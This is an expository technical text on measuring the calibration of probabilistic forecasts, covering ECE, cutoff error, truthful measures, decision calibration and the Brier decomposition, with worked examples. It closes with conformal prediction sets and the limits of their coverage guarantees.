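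Cutoff error is testable in the sense that, for any model and data, the estimate from n cases is within (20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n of the true value with probability 1 − δ. The large constant makes this guarantee of little practical use. At 95% confidence, it allows an error of 0.22 with 10,000 cases, and reducing that to 0.02 would take about 1.3 million cases. Actual estimation errors are probably much smaller than this worst-case bound.

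### How a tiny change can ruin decisions

Rossellini and colleagues use a simple example to show why the distance from calibration isn't actionable. Let X be 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, and let Y = X, so the input determines the outcome. A model that predicts 0.75 for every input is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE and its distance from calibration are both zero.

Now change the forecast by a small amount ε, so that the model reports 0.75 − ε when X = 1 and 0.75 + ε when X = 0. With ε = 0.01, it reports 74% when the event is certain to happen and 76% when it is certain not to. The constant forecast of 0.75 is still only ε away, so the distance from calibration is at most ε. But the two forecasts now identify two groups with true frequencies of 1 and 0, and the ECE is

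0.75 × (1 − (0.75 − ε)) + 0.25 × (0.75 + ε) = 3/8 + ε.

Suppose someone must decide whether to take a precaution, with a loss of 0.75 for a false alarm and 0.25 for a missed event. Acting minimizes the expected loss when the event's probability is at least 0.75. A person who trusts the new forecasts acts only when the forecast is 0.75 + ε. They therefore act when nothing will happen and do nothing when the event is certain. Their expected loss is 0.25 × 0.75 from false alarms plus 0.75 × 0.25 from missed events, or 3/8. Doing the reverse would reduce it to zero. Under the constant forecast, the same person would always act, with an expected loss of 3/16, so a change of one percentage point doubles the loss. Cutoff error does detect the problem, because the interval containing only the lower forecast already gives 3/16 + 0.75ε.

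A version of this example first appeared as an argument against ECE. Błasiok and colleagues, who introduced the distance from calibration in 2023, thought it undesirable that a slight change in the forecasts could make a measure jump from 0 to 3/8. The jump is undesirable if the change in the forecasts is rounding noise, but it is reasonable when people act on a sharp threshold, because their losses also jump.

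For ECE, the guarantee about decisions is

(loss from acting on f) − (lowest loss from any rule based on f) ≤ ECE.

This holds for every threshold τ, with a false alarm costing τ and a missed event 1 − τ. If the true ECE of the model in the table is 0.072, no reinterpretation of its stated risks could save a doctor more than 0.072 per patient on this scale, whatever the doctor's threshold. For cutoff error, the corresponding bound is

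(loss from acting on f) − (lowest loss from any monotone rule based on f) ≤ 2 × Cutoff.

A monotone rule never switches back to an earlier decision as the forecast rises. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. This is reasonable for a person reading a weather forecast, but less so for a developer, who with enough data could discover that a model's 30% forecasts are worse than its 60% ones and correct them.

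They also simulated 100 models, many of them too simple for their data. Low ECE and low cutoff error were associated with small avoidable losses, while the distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with those losses.

The choice of measure also affects which recalibration methods have guarantees. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, is guaranteed to reach a low cutoff error given enough data, whereas Platt scaling, which adjusts only a slope and a shift, can leave a model miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Berta and colleagues still found that Platt scaling did better than ordinary isotonic regression in practice. The two results are compatible because a guarantee covers the worst case, while typical datasets may suit a simple correction well.

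### Why honest forecasts can score worse

On a finite sample, a forecaster can often improve its calibration score by withholding information. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities for T people are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports them exactly. No two reports are the same, so the ECE on the sample compares each report with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and every gap is at least 1/3. If a forecaster reports 0.5 for everyone, the ECE is the gap between 0.5 and the average outcome, and this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Even a forecaster who always reports slightly more than 0.5, and so is miscalibrated, scores better than the honest one.

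The problem can arise even when many forecasts are identical. Take 1,000 patients drawn at random from a population in which half have a 10% risk and half a 50% risk. A model that predicts these true risks has an expected ECE of about 0.014 on the sample, from chance alone. A model that predicts 30% for everyone has an expected ECE of about 0.012, because pooling all the patients reduces the effect of chance. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all the forecasts with their average never raises the error under the earlier measures they consider, including the distance from calibration, whatever the outcomes. A developer who picks the model with the lowest measured error may therefore pick the less informative one.

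The Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a measure of calibration, since it stays well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that is truthful and does fall to zero, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). For forecasts r_t and outcomes y_t, it works as follows:

1. Pick a cut-off q at random between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below q and the rest.
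2. In each of the two bins, add up the differences r_t − y_t and square the sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T².
4. Average the result over all possible values of q.

The method is truthful because variances add when outcomes are independent. If the forecasts are also honest, the expected square of the sum in a bin equals the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in it, where p is the true probability. The total over the two bins is then the same wherever the cut-off falls, so a forecaster gains nothing by changing which cases share a bin. Misreporting can only add a squared bias to that total. Ordinary binned measures with squared gaps divide by the number of cases in each bin, which lets forecasters improve their expected score by putting every case in the same bin.

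For the 1,000 patients, the expected ATB is 0.17/1,000 = 0.00017 for the model that reports the true risks and 0.21/1,000 = 0.00021 for the model that always reports 30%. The honest model now comes out ahead. (The numerators 0.17 and 0.21 are the two models' Brier scores.)

Like the distance from calibration, ATB can be close to zero even when acting on the forecasts leads to large losses, because small changes in the forecasts change it only slightly. With forecasts of 74% and 76%, for example, the random cut-off falls between them only about 2% of the time, so ATB stays close to zero while the person acting on the forecasts loses 3/8.

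Such compromises may be unavoidable when a forecaster makes predictions one after another and learns each outcome before making the next. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that in this setting no truthful measure can both bound the losses of everyone who relies on the forecasts and give a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coins. One reason is that people's decisions change abruptly at thresholds. They also found that one earlier measure gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate their uncertainty.

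The conflict largely disappears if some random noise affects each true probability, so that it rarely falls exactly on a threshold. Under this assumption, Qiao and Zhao obtain a measure that protects decision makers and is approximately truthful. This measure is essentially the cutoff error computed on a random subset of the forecasts.

### A guarantee for every decision maker

A low cutoff error protects only people who follow monotone rules. A stronger standard is "full swap regret", which compares a person's results with the best they could have achieved by replacing each action, every time they took it, with another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half the days and an 80% chance on the other half, and both figures are accurate. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days makes the right choice 80% of the time. They wouldn't do better by leaving it at home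 on those days or carrying it on the others, so their swap regret is zero. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who acts on its forecasts has any swap regret, whatever their options and preferences.

One could measure miscalibration by the largest swap regret that any decision maker could suffer, with utilities scaled between 0 and 1. This quantity, the calibration decision loss, lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE, but it isn't testable. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that no measure can both bound the swap regret of everyone who takes the forecasts at face value and fall to zero on large samples from a calibrated model. When every forecast in a sample is different, a swap chosen in hindsight can always fit each outcome perfectly.

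Their solution is to have people round the forecasts before acting on them, so that many cases share the same forecast and one can check how often the event happened in those cases. The new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), rounds each forecast randomly up or down to a multiple of 1/m, keeping the average the same. With m = 4, for example, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0.75 with probability 0.4. The measure then estimates the worst decision loss from the rounded forecasts, using a formula that corrects for the rounding. Finer rounding (a larger m) reveals more miscalibration but leaves fewer cases for each value, so the method tries m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and picks the one that best balances the measured loss against 1/m.

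If the SCDL is at most α, a person who rounds the forecasts to the matching precision and acts on the result has a swap regret of at most 4α, whatever decision they face. The table compares the measures, and its second column shows how the estimation error shrinks as the number of test cases T grows.

| Measure | Estimation error | Guarantee for decisions | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | need not shrink | any decision | no |
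| ECE of rounded forecasts | 1/∛T | any decision, if the user rounds too | no |
| Distance from calibration | 1/√T | none | no |
| Cutoff error | 1/√T | monotone rules only | no |
| ATB | 1/√T | none | yes |
| SCDL | 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor | any decision, if the user rounds too | not shown |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data at a rate of 1/√T and 1,000 times as much at 1/∛T. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with this kind of guarantee can do better than 1/√T.

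The guarantee compares the person only with others who take different actions on the same rounded forecasts. In the 3/8 example, rounding to quarters turns both 74% and 76% into 75% almost every time. This prevents the disastrous reversal but discards the information that 74% means the event is certain.

The experiments support SCDL, but not decisively. On samples of 1,000 cases, SCDL had the smallest standard deviation of four measures in three of the four settings reported. But in those three settings its values were also smaller than those of cutoff error and binned ECE, and its standard deviation was the smallest relative to the size of the values in only one of them. When the researchers reversed a model's forecasts, so that the best correction was no longer monotone, cutoff error stopped tracking swap regret. SCDL still correlated moderately with swap regret, but ordinary ECE correlated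 highly with it.

### Measures for predicted quantities

Researchers agree even less on how to measure calibration when the output is a quantity such as a temperature. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared the common metrics on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. For each dataset they trained an ensemble of five neural networks, which output a mean and a standard deviation for every case.

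The metrics fell into two main groups that often ranked the results differently. One consisted mostly of proper scoring rules, which respond to accuracy as well as calibration. The other compared stated and actual frequencies or errors within bins or at set confidence levels. When the researchers then applied four recalibration methods to the real datasets, at least one metric improved and another worsened in nearly every case, so a developer could make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing the metric afterwards.

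To find out which metrics to trust, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated forecasts that they regarded as perfectly calibrated, spoiled them in four ways, and checked whether each metric got worse by at least 3%. They judged two metrics the most dependable:

- **Expected normalized calibration error (ENCE)** sorts predictions into bins by their stated standard deviation and compares it with the actual typical error in each bin. If the stated figure is 2°F and the actual one is 3°F, the bin's relative error is 0.5. ENCE is the average over all bins.
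- **Coverage width-based criterion (CWC)** is the average width of the prediction intervals, multiplied by a penalty if they contain the true value less often than they should. With the usual settings, 95% intervals that contain it only 90% of the time get a score about 13 times their width.

The results are weaker evidence against the proper scoring rules than they appear. Most of the rules did not detect the error when the researchers cut every stated standard deviation by 10%. But for a normal distribution, that error raises the expected log loss by only about 0.012, so a score that measures the overall quality of a forecast should hardly change.

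The test that shrank every predicted mean by 10% is even more doubtful. The simulation drew each prediction at random around the true value, whereas calibration requires the true values to be spread correctly around the prediction. Shrinking predictions made this way can improve them. If the true value is 10 and the predictions scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5, shrinking reduces the mean squared error from 25 to 1 + 0.81 × 25 = 21.25. Scores improved under several proper scoring rules, which the study counts as a mistake, but the predictions may well have been better.

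The finding about sample size doesn't depend on these judgements. When the researchers repeated the simulation 100 times, the metrics most often missed the damage on the two smallest datasets, which had 164 and 206 cases. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend using at least 500 to 1,000 cases with about ten bins, and reporting several metrics instead of one.

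## Is calibration necessary or sufficient for good decisions?

Calibration lets people take a model's probabilities at face value. If the whole predicted distribution is calibrated, then acting on each prediction as if it were the truth is the best policy available to someone who sees only the predictions, and the average payoff is the one that the predictions imply. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves this in a few lines:

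1. Take all the cases that receive the same prediction q. Someone who sees only q can't tell these cases apart, so their policy has to treat them all alike.
2. Because the model is calibrated, outcome k occurs in a share q_k of these cases. If u(k, a) is the payoff from action a when the outcome is k, the average payoff from a is the sum of q_k × u(k, a) over all outcomes.
3. A person who believes the prediction computes exactly this sum for each action and picks the action with the highest value. No other choice does better on these cases.
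4. The same argument applies to every other prediction, and so to the average over all cases.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, half have a 10% risk of illness (group A) and half have a 50% risk (group B). Suppose that treating a healthy patient causes a loss of 3 units, failing to treat an ill one causes a loss of 7, and correct decisions cause none. The average loss for a patient with risk p is then 3(1 − p) if treated and 7p if not, so the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 30%. With forecasts of 10% and 50%, the doctor treats only group B and expects 250 unnecessary treatments and 50 missed illnesses, for a total loss of 750 + 350 = 1,100. The actual loss is also 1,100, apart from chance variation.

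The proof covers only people who see nothing but the prediction, whereas a real doctor also sees the patient. It also assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome. If the treatment is more dangerous for patients over 80, the doctor needs forecasts that are calibrated among those patients, and overall calibration doesn't ensure this. Finally, the policy is the best one on average and may be wrong for a particular patient. (Someone who cares more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average can work from a prediction set instead, as Simeone also shows.)

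### Why calibration is not sufficient

The model that forecasts 30% for everyone is calibrated too, so the proof applies to it. No forecast is above 30%, so the doctor treats nobody and misses 300 illnesses, at a cost of 2,100. Treating everybody would cost the same. The forecast cost is again correct, and nobody could do better using these forecasts alone, but the cost is almost twice as high as with the other calibrated model.

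The Brier score registers the difference, because it combines calibration with informativeness. Take a set of cases that all receive the forecast c, and let ȳ be the frequency of the event among them. The average squared error in this set is

average of (c − y)² = (c − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The term (c − ȳ)² is the squared calibration gap. The term ȳ(1 − ȳ) is the variance of the outcomes within the set, and it stays the same whatever number the model attaches to these cases. Averaging over all the sets gives

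Brier score = calibration score + refinement score,

where a low refinement score means that the model has sorted the cases into sets with similar outcomes. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the calibration score is zero and the refinement score is the average of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 0.17. For the constant forecast, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two groups' risks around the overall rate of 30%, since each group is 0.2 away from it. One can therefore also write the Brier score as miscalibration, plus the variance of the outcomes overall, minus the informativeness of the sorting:

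0.17 = 0 + 0.21 − 0.04.

The table applies the split to four models and adds the costs for the doctor who treats above 30%.

| Forecasts for A and B | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Cost the forecasts imply | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 30%, 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 5%, 25% | 0.0325 | 0.17 | 0.2025 | 1,050 | 2,100 |
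| 50%, 10% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1,100 | 3,100 |

A calibrated model with a better Brier score can still be worse for a given user. Suppose another model assigns a probability of 100% to 100 patients, all of whom are ill, and about 22% to the other 900, of whom 200 are ill. It is calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.156 is better than 0.17. But our doctor would leave the 900 untreated because 22% is below the 30% threshold, and would miss 200 illnesses, at a cost of 1,400 instead of 1,100. The model is very informative about 100 patients but doesn't help the doctor decide which of the others to treat.

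Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that a forecaster whose calibration score goes to zero under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper scoring rule. They also show that refinement scores don't carry over in this way, so one of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can be better under the Brier score and worse under another proper rule. A hospital that knows its own costs should therefore compare calibrated models by those costs.

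### When calibration is not necessary

The model in the third row of the table halves every risk. This keeps the patients in the same order, so a clinic that only ranks them loses nothing, as with the earlier model that reported a tenth of each risk. The doctor who treats patients with a reported risk above 30% treats nobody, and has a loss of 2,100 instead of the expected 1,050.

A doctor with a threshold of 20% would make the right decisions with the same forecasts, since group B's forecast of 25% and true probability of 50% are both above the threshold, and group A's forecast of 5% and true probability of 10% are both below it. The halved forecasts lead to mistakes only for thresholds between 5% and 10%, where the doctor wrongly leaves group A untreated, and between 25% and 50%, where the doctor wrongly leaves group B untreated. So to decide correctly, someone with a single threshold only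 needs forecasts that fall on the correct side of it.

If the doctor knows that the model halves every risk, she can correct the forecasts by doubling them. More generally, people can undo any known distortion that keeps the forecasts different for cases with different risks. Even the model in the last row, which swaps the two groups, has a refinement score of 0.17, and someone who knows about the swap can recover the true risks. Relabelling can't recover them from the constant forecast, because it is the same for everyone.

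An uncalibrated forecaster can be more valuable than a calibrated one. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example where it rains only on odd days. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is miscalibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.0625 and perfectly separates the wet days from the dry ones.

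An unknown distortion can be learned from outcomes. Foster and Hart's method replaces each forecast with how often the event occurred when the forecaster gave that same forecast before. If it has rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, the method changes the next 70% forecast to 40%. They prove that, for any sequence of weather and forecasts, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration score, apart from an error that vanishes over time. The method needs repeated forecasts and observed outcomes, so a hospital that never follows up its untreated patients lacks the data to learn the correction.

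How much miscalibration costs depends on the user, and Foster and Hart give an exact formula. Each decision problem defines its own proper scoring rule, namely the loss from acting on the forecast. That loss splits into calibration and refinement just as the Brier score does, and the calibration part equals the user's regret, which is the amount they could have saved with the best possible reinterpretation of the forecasts. For the doctor with the 30% threshold, the cost per patient is

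- 2.1 = 1.0 + 1.1 with the halved forecasts,
- 2.1 = 0 + 2.1 with the constant forecast.

The two models are equally costly, but recalibration would save 1.0 per patient with the halved forecasts and nothing with the constant one.

This explains the earlier result that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no user has any regret. Calibration is therefore necessary when a developer gives the same probabilities to users with unknown aims and wants all of them to be able to rely on those probabilities without adjustment. It isn't necessary for a user who only ranks cases, who knows how the probabilities are distorted, or whose decision threshold lies where the errors do no harm.

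### Calibration for a limited set of decisions

Many models serve users who fall between these extremes. A company that sells a skin-disease classifier doesn't know what each hospital will do with it, but it can be fairly sure that hospitals choose among a handful of treatments. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define a form of calibration for this situation. A model is "decision calibrated" for a set of loss functions and decision rules if

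E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(f(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(f(X)))]

for every loss function ℓ and rule δ in the set with the same available actions. Here f(X) is the predicted distribution, δ turns it into an action, Y is the actual outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the prediction. The left side is the loss that a user can calculate in advance, and the right side is the loss they will really suffer on average.

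If the set contains the best rule for each loss function, users can't reduce their average loss by switching to a rule in the set designed for another user, and the average loss they expect matches the one they incur.

For a doctor who treats patients above a fixed risk threshold, it is enough that the average forecast matches the share of patients who are ill, among both the treated and the untreated. Suppose a model correctly reports a risk of 10% for group A, but reports 40% for half of group B and 60% for the other half, although everyone in B has a risk of 50%. The model is miscalibrated, but a doctor who treats above 30% treats all of B, correctly expects half of them to be ill, and makes the same decisions as with the true risks. A doctor with a threshold of 45% would leave half of B untreated, even though their true risk is above the threshold.

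Decision calibration still requires more than correct decisions. Using the halved forecasts, the doctor with the 20% threshold treated the right patients but would expect 375 unnecessary treatments and 25 missed illnesses, when the true figures are 250 and 50. These errors matter to a hospital that has to budget for unnecessary treatments and missed illnesses.

For yes-or-no questions, requiring the averages to match at every possible threshold brings back full calibration. If they match above 30% and also above 31%, they match for the forecasts in between, and one can make the interval as narrow as one likes. (Cutoff calibration error relies on the same intervals.)

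Checking calibration of the whole distribution can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. Decision calibration can require much less when there are many answers, because someone choosing among K actions divides the possible lists of probabilities into K regions, one for each action, and only the averages within those regions affect them. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed to check and achieve approximate decision calibration for all users with K actions grows only polynomially with K and the number of answers.

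Their framework also shows who can rely on the weaker definitions of calibration. Top-answer calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name an answer or say "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. Class-by-class calibration is enough for people whose decision concerns a single answer, such as whether a lesion is melanoma. Serving every possible user requires calibration of the whole distribution.

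One algorithm for recalibrating a model searches for the division into K regions for which predictions and outcomes disagree most, shifts the predictions in each region by the average error there, and repeats. In a test on a classifier that sorts skin lesions into seven categories, the actual loss for a hospital choosing whether to treat was generally much greater than the model's probabilities implied. After recalibration, the actual and implied losses almost matched.

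In a further test with three actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions, the gap between expected and actual loss shrank within about five steps. The actual loss fell only slightly, so users mainly gained a better idea of how well their decisions would turn out. Random loss functions may differ a lot from those of real hospitals. On photos with up to 1,000 classes, the method still narrowed the gap, but by less.

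Finding the worst division is the difficult part. Zhao and colleagues used an approximation that a computer can optimise step by step, but they did not prove that it finds the worst division efficiently. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the difficulty is inherent. Even with two actions, decision calibration is computationally inefficient, although it needs only a modest amount of data. Zhao and colleagues also warn that decision calibration, like other forms of calibration, guarantees nothing about an individual patient.

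### Should forecasters trust their own calibration?

Statisticians and philosophers debated the value of calibration long before it became a practical concern in machine learning. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid called calibration "not by itself a sufficient condition" for good forecasts, since someone who always reports the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. Dawid mainly studied coherent forecasters, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and so never commit them to bets that are certain to lose. Dawid proved that if such forecasters learn each outcome before making the next forecast, they must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

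The reason is that each forecast is the forecaster's own expected value for the outcome, given everything known so far. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, each error therefore has an expected value of zero, and the errors must cancel out over a long series of days. This holds for the days with a forecast near 30%, and for any other selection of days made before seeing the outcomes.

Dawid found this conclusion troubling. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's temperature, and the temperature exceeds it on 80% of days over many years. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, whether the temperature exceeds the median each day is like an independent toss of a fair coin. A coherent forecaster must therefore attribute the record to chance, however long it gets. They can't recalibrate either, because today's forecast already took the whole record into account, and a correction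 would give one event two probabilities on the same information. Coherence thus requires forecasters to give zero probability to long-run miscalibration, which could well happen, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated.

Dawid concluded that a forecaster should sometimes give up coherence and revise their probabilities. He saw no such dilemma for a statistical system, like a medical diagnosis program, because its users never regarded it as infallible and will change or discard it when its predictions conflict with the facts. A developer who recalibrates a neural network is in the same position as those users.

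In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but disputed its interpretation. He argued that coherence is only internal consistency and doesn't imply that a person's beliefs fit the world. No human can have the beliefs that the theorem assumes, because that would require anticipating every future observation and discovery and deciding in advance how to respond to each. Since the theorem concerns an infinite sequence, no finite record contradicts it.

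Feedback is also essential to the theorem. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that without feedback, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. For example, suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Someone who must forecast 1,000 tosses in advance should give each a 50% chance of heads, even though they know these forecasts will be miscalibrated because either all the tosses or none will land heads.

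Teddy Seidenfeld used Dawid's theorem in 1985 to argue against calibration as a standard. If every coherent forecaster is sure of being calibrated in the long run, then long-run calibration gives them no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, Seidenfeld argued, a calibration score gives forecasters an incentive to hedge by reporting the more predictable frequency in a large class instead of using all their evidence about the particular case. For example, the constant 30% forecast has a lower expected calibration error on a sample of 1,000 patients than the true risks do. Scoring forecasters with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score removes this incentive, so the objection applies to ranking forecasters by calibration alone. It doesn't affect the benefit of calibration to people who act on the forecasts.

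### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid left open whether any coherent forecasting method would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. Once we know a forecaster's method, we can describe weather for which its forecasts are miscalibrated, such as weather where the probability of rain is 70% whenever the forecast is 20%, and 20% whenever the forecast is 80%.

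Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, show that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on every sequence of outcomes, with no knowledge of the weather. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose any sequence and can prevent a forecaster who doesn't randomise from being calibrated.

Randomising helps when an adversary who controls the weather tries to make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it sunny otherwise. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, and the adversary must choose the weather without knowing the result, rain is about equally frequent after both forecasts. If that frequency drifts away from 50%, the forecaster adjusts the forecasts to follow it. The method fails if someone who controls the outcome sees the forecast first. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and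 Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a person who makes an event happen exactly when its forecast is below 50%, which keeps the error at 50 percentage points or more.

The proof in Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), relies on the minimax theorem from game theory. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, including any randomness in it, they could calculate the probability of rain each day, round it to a value on a fixed list, and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem implies that a single randomised method does equally well without that knowledge.

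A good calibration record is therefore poor evidence of expertise. Checking calibration on more subsets of days can expose some uninformed forecasts. Suppose the weather repeats a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. However, Foster and Vohra report that an ignorant forecaster can pass all such checks in the long run, even if the checks cover every rule for selecting days that a computer could carry out.

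A forecaster who knows nothing can pass many tests besides calibration. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about pass-or-fail tests that end after a fixed number of days. If anyone who reports the true probabilities has, say, a 95% chance of passing such a test, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also have a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather turns out to be. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known tests.

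Foster and Hart reply that we should judge expertise by the Brier score. Randomising can bring the calibration score close to zero, but not the refinement score. If rain is a fair coin toss each day, nobody can keep the Brier score below 0.25 in the long run. Scoring lower requires finding a pattern in the weather.

This doesn't contradict Sandroni's theorem, because no single pass mark for the Brier score suits every kind of weather. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses would fail with a mark of 0.2, and someone who always says 50% would pass with a mark of 0.25. The score is useful for comparing forecasters on the same days, and a comparison with the constant forecast already identifies many who know nothing. Foster and Hart still want forecasts to be calibrated because users benefit. With their method of correcting forecasts from past outcomes, an expert can remove miscalibration without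 giving up what they know.

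## What do prediction sets with guaranteed coverage promise?

The coverage of a prediction set or interval is the share of cases in which it contains the true answer. Conformal prediction guarantees a chosen level of coverage for any model, even a poor one, using a finite amount of data. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. The most common version, split conformal prediction, takes only a few lines of code.

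### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and a doctor wants a range that contains the actual drop with probability 1 − α.

1. **Hold out data.** Set aside n patients whose outcomes are known and whom the developer didn't use to train the model.
2. **Score each case.** The score measures how badly the true answer fits the model's output. For a quantity, it can be the size of the error. For a diagnosis, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct one.
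3. **Take the adjusted quantile.** Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up to get k. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score.
4. **Form the set.** For a new patient, include every answer whose score would be at most q.

Suppose ten held-out patients have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 16 mmHg. For 80% coverage, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to k = 9, so the threshold q is the ninth-smallest error, 11 mmHg. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the interval runs from 1 to 23. For 90% coverage, k = 10 and q = 16, so the interval runs from −4 to 28, which includes a rise in blood pressure of up to 4 mmHg. For 95% coverage, k = 11, but there are only ten errors, so the threshold is infinite and the interval contains every possible value. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out patients.

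### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee needs the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Patients from two different hospitals usually aren't, if one hospital supplies the held-out cases and the other the new ones. (Some conformal methods allow for such changes, a matter for the next section.)

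Given exchangeability, the proof is short:

1. Let S be the new patient's score for the true answer. We don't know it yet, but it exists.
2. Since every order is equally probable, S is equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 scores, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1), if there are no ties.
3. The set contains the true answer exactly when S is at most q, which happens when S is among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores.
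4. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because we rounded k up.

With ten patients and k = 9, coverage is 9/11, or 82%. Using the eighth of the ten scores, the obvious choice for 80% coverage, would give only 8/11, or 73%. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so with 1,000 held-out cases and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 90.1%.

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. A bad model makes large errors on the held-out patients, so its intervals are wide. The model must not be trained on those patients, however, because its errors on them would then be smaller than its errors on new patients.

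Conformal prediction doesn't require splitting the data. In the original "full" version, one adds the new patient to the data with a trial answer, trains the model on everything, and keeps the trial answer if its score isn't unusually large. This uses all the data for training but requires much more computing. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, treat the check on each trial answer as a test of whether the completed data still look exchangeable. They also give a new proof that any method which guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction.

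*Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) points out that the 90% is also an average over the sets of held-out data a developer could have drawn. If each clinic used ten held-out patients and a 90% target, one clinic in ten would get a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of its future patients. With 1,000 held-out patients, a clinic's coverage typically differs from 90% by only about one percentage point.

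### Average coverage and coverage for each patient

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage (usually called "marginal"):

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the prediction set for a patient with inputs X. A patient would prefer conditional coverage:

P(Y in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients in two equal groups, the drug might have a predictable effect in group A and an erratic one in group B. Split conformal prediction with the absolute prediction error as its score gives every patient an interval of the same width. Those intervals might contain the true answer for 100% of group A and 80% of group B. The guarantee still holds because coverage averages 90% across all patients, but the error rate in group B is 20%, twice the advertised rate.

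Prediction intervals can meet the guarantee overall and still fail for a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose 95% intervals are never right for patients under 25, which the guarantee allows if coverage among older patients is high enough to keep the overall rate at 95%. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives an example from drug discovery, where the intervals may be too narrow specifically for the most promising compounds.

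### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every input

No method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage, meaning coverage at each individual input, without assumptions about the data. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that intervals with this guarantee must have infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value never recurs. If the input is a detailed patient record, for example, the held-out data contain no other patient with exactly the same record. The data therefore place no limit on that patient's outcome, and the interval has to allow for any value.

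The proof by Tibshirani and colleagues also covers questions with a finite number of possible answers. The expected size of the prediction set must be at least 1 − α times that number, which is 1.8 for a yes-or-no question at 90% coverage. A method that ignores the patient and returns both answers with probability 90%, and an empty set otherwise, would do equally well.

Coverage for every single input may be too much to ask, so Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A trivial way to meet it is to raise the average coverage to 1 − αδ, which is 99.5% for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. Even if all the errors (0.5% of patients) fell in one subgroup containing a tenth of the patients, coverage in that subgroup would still be 95%.

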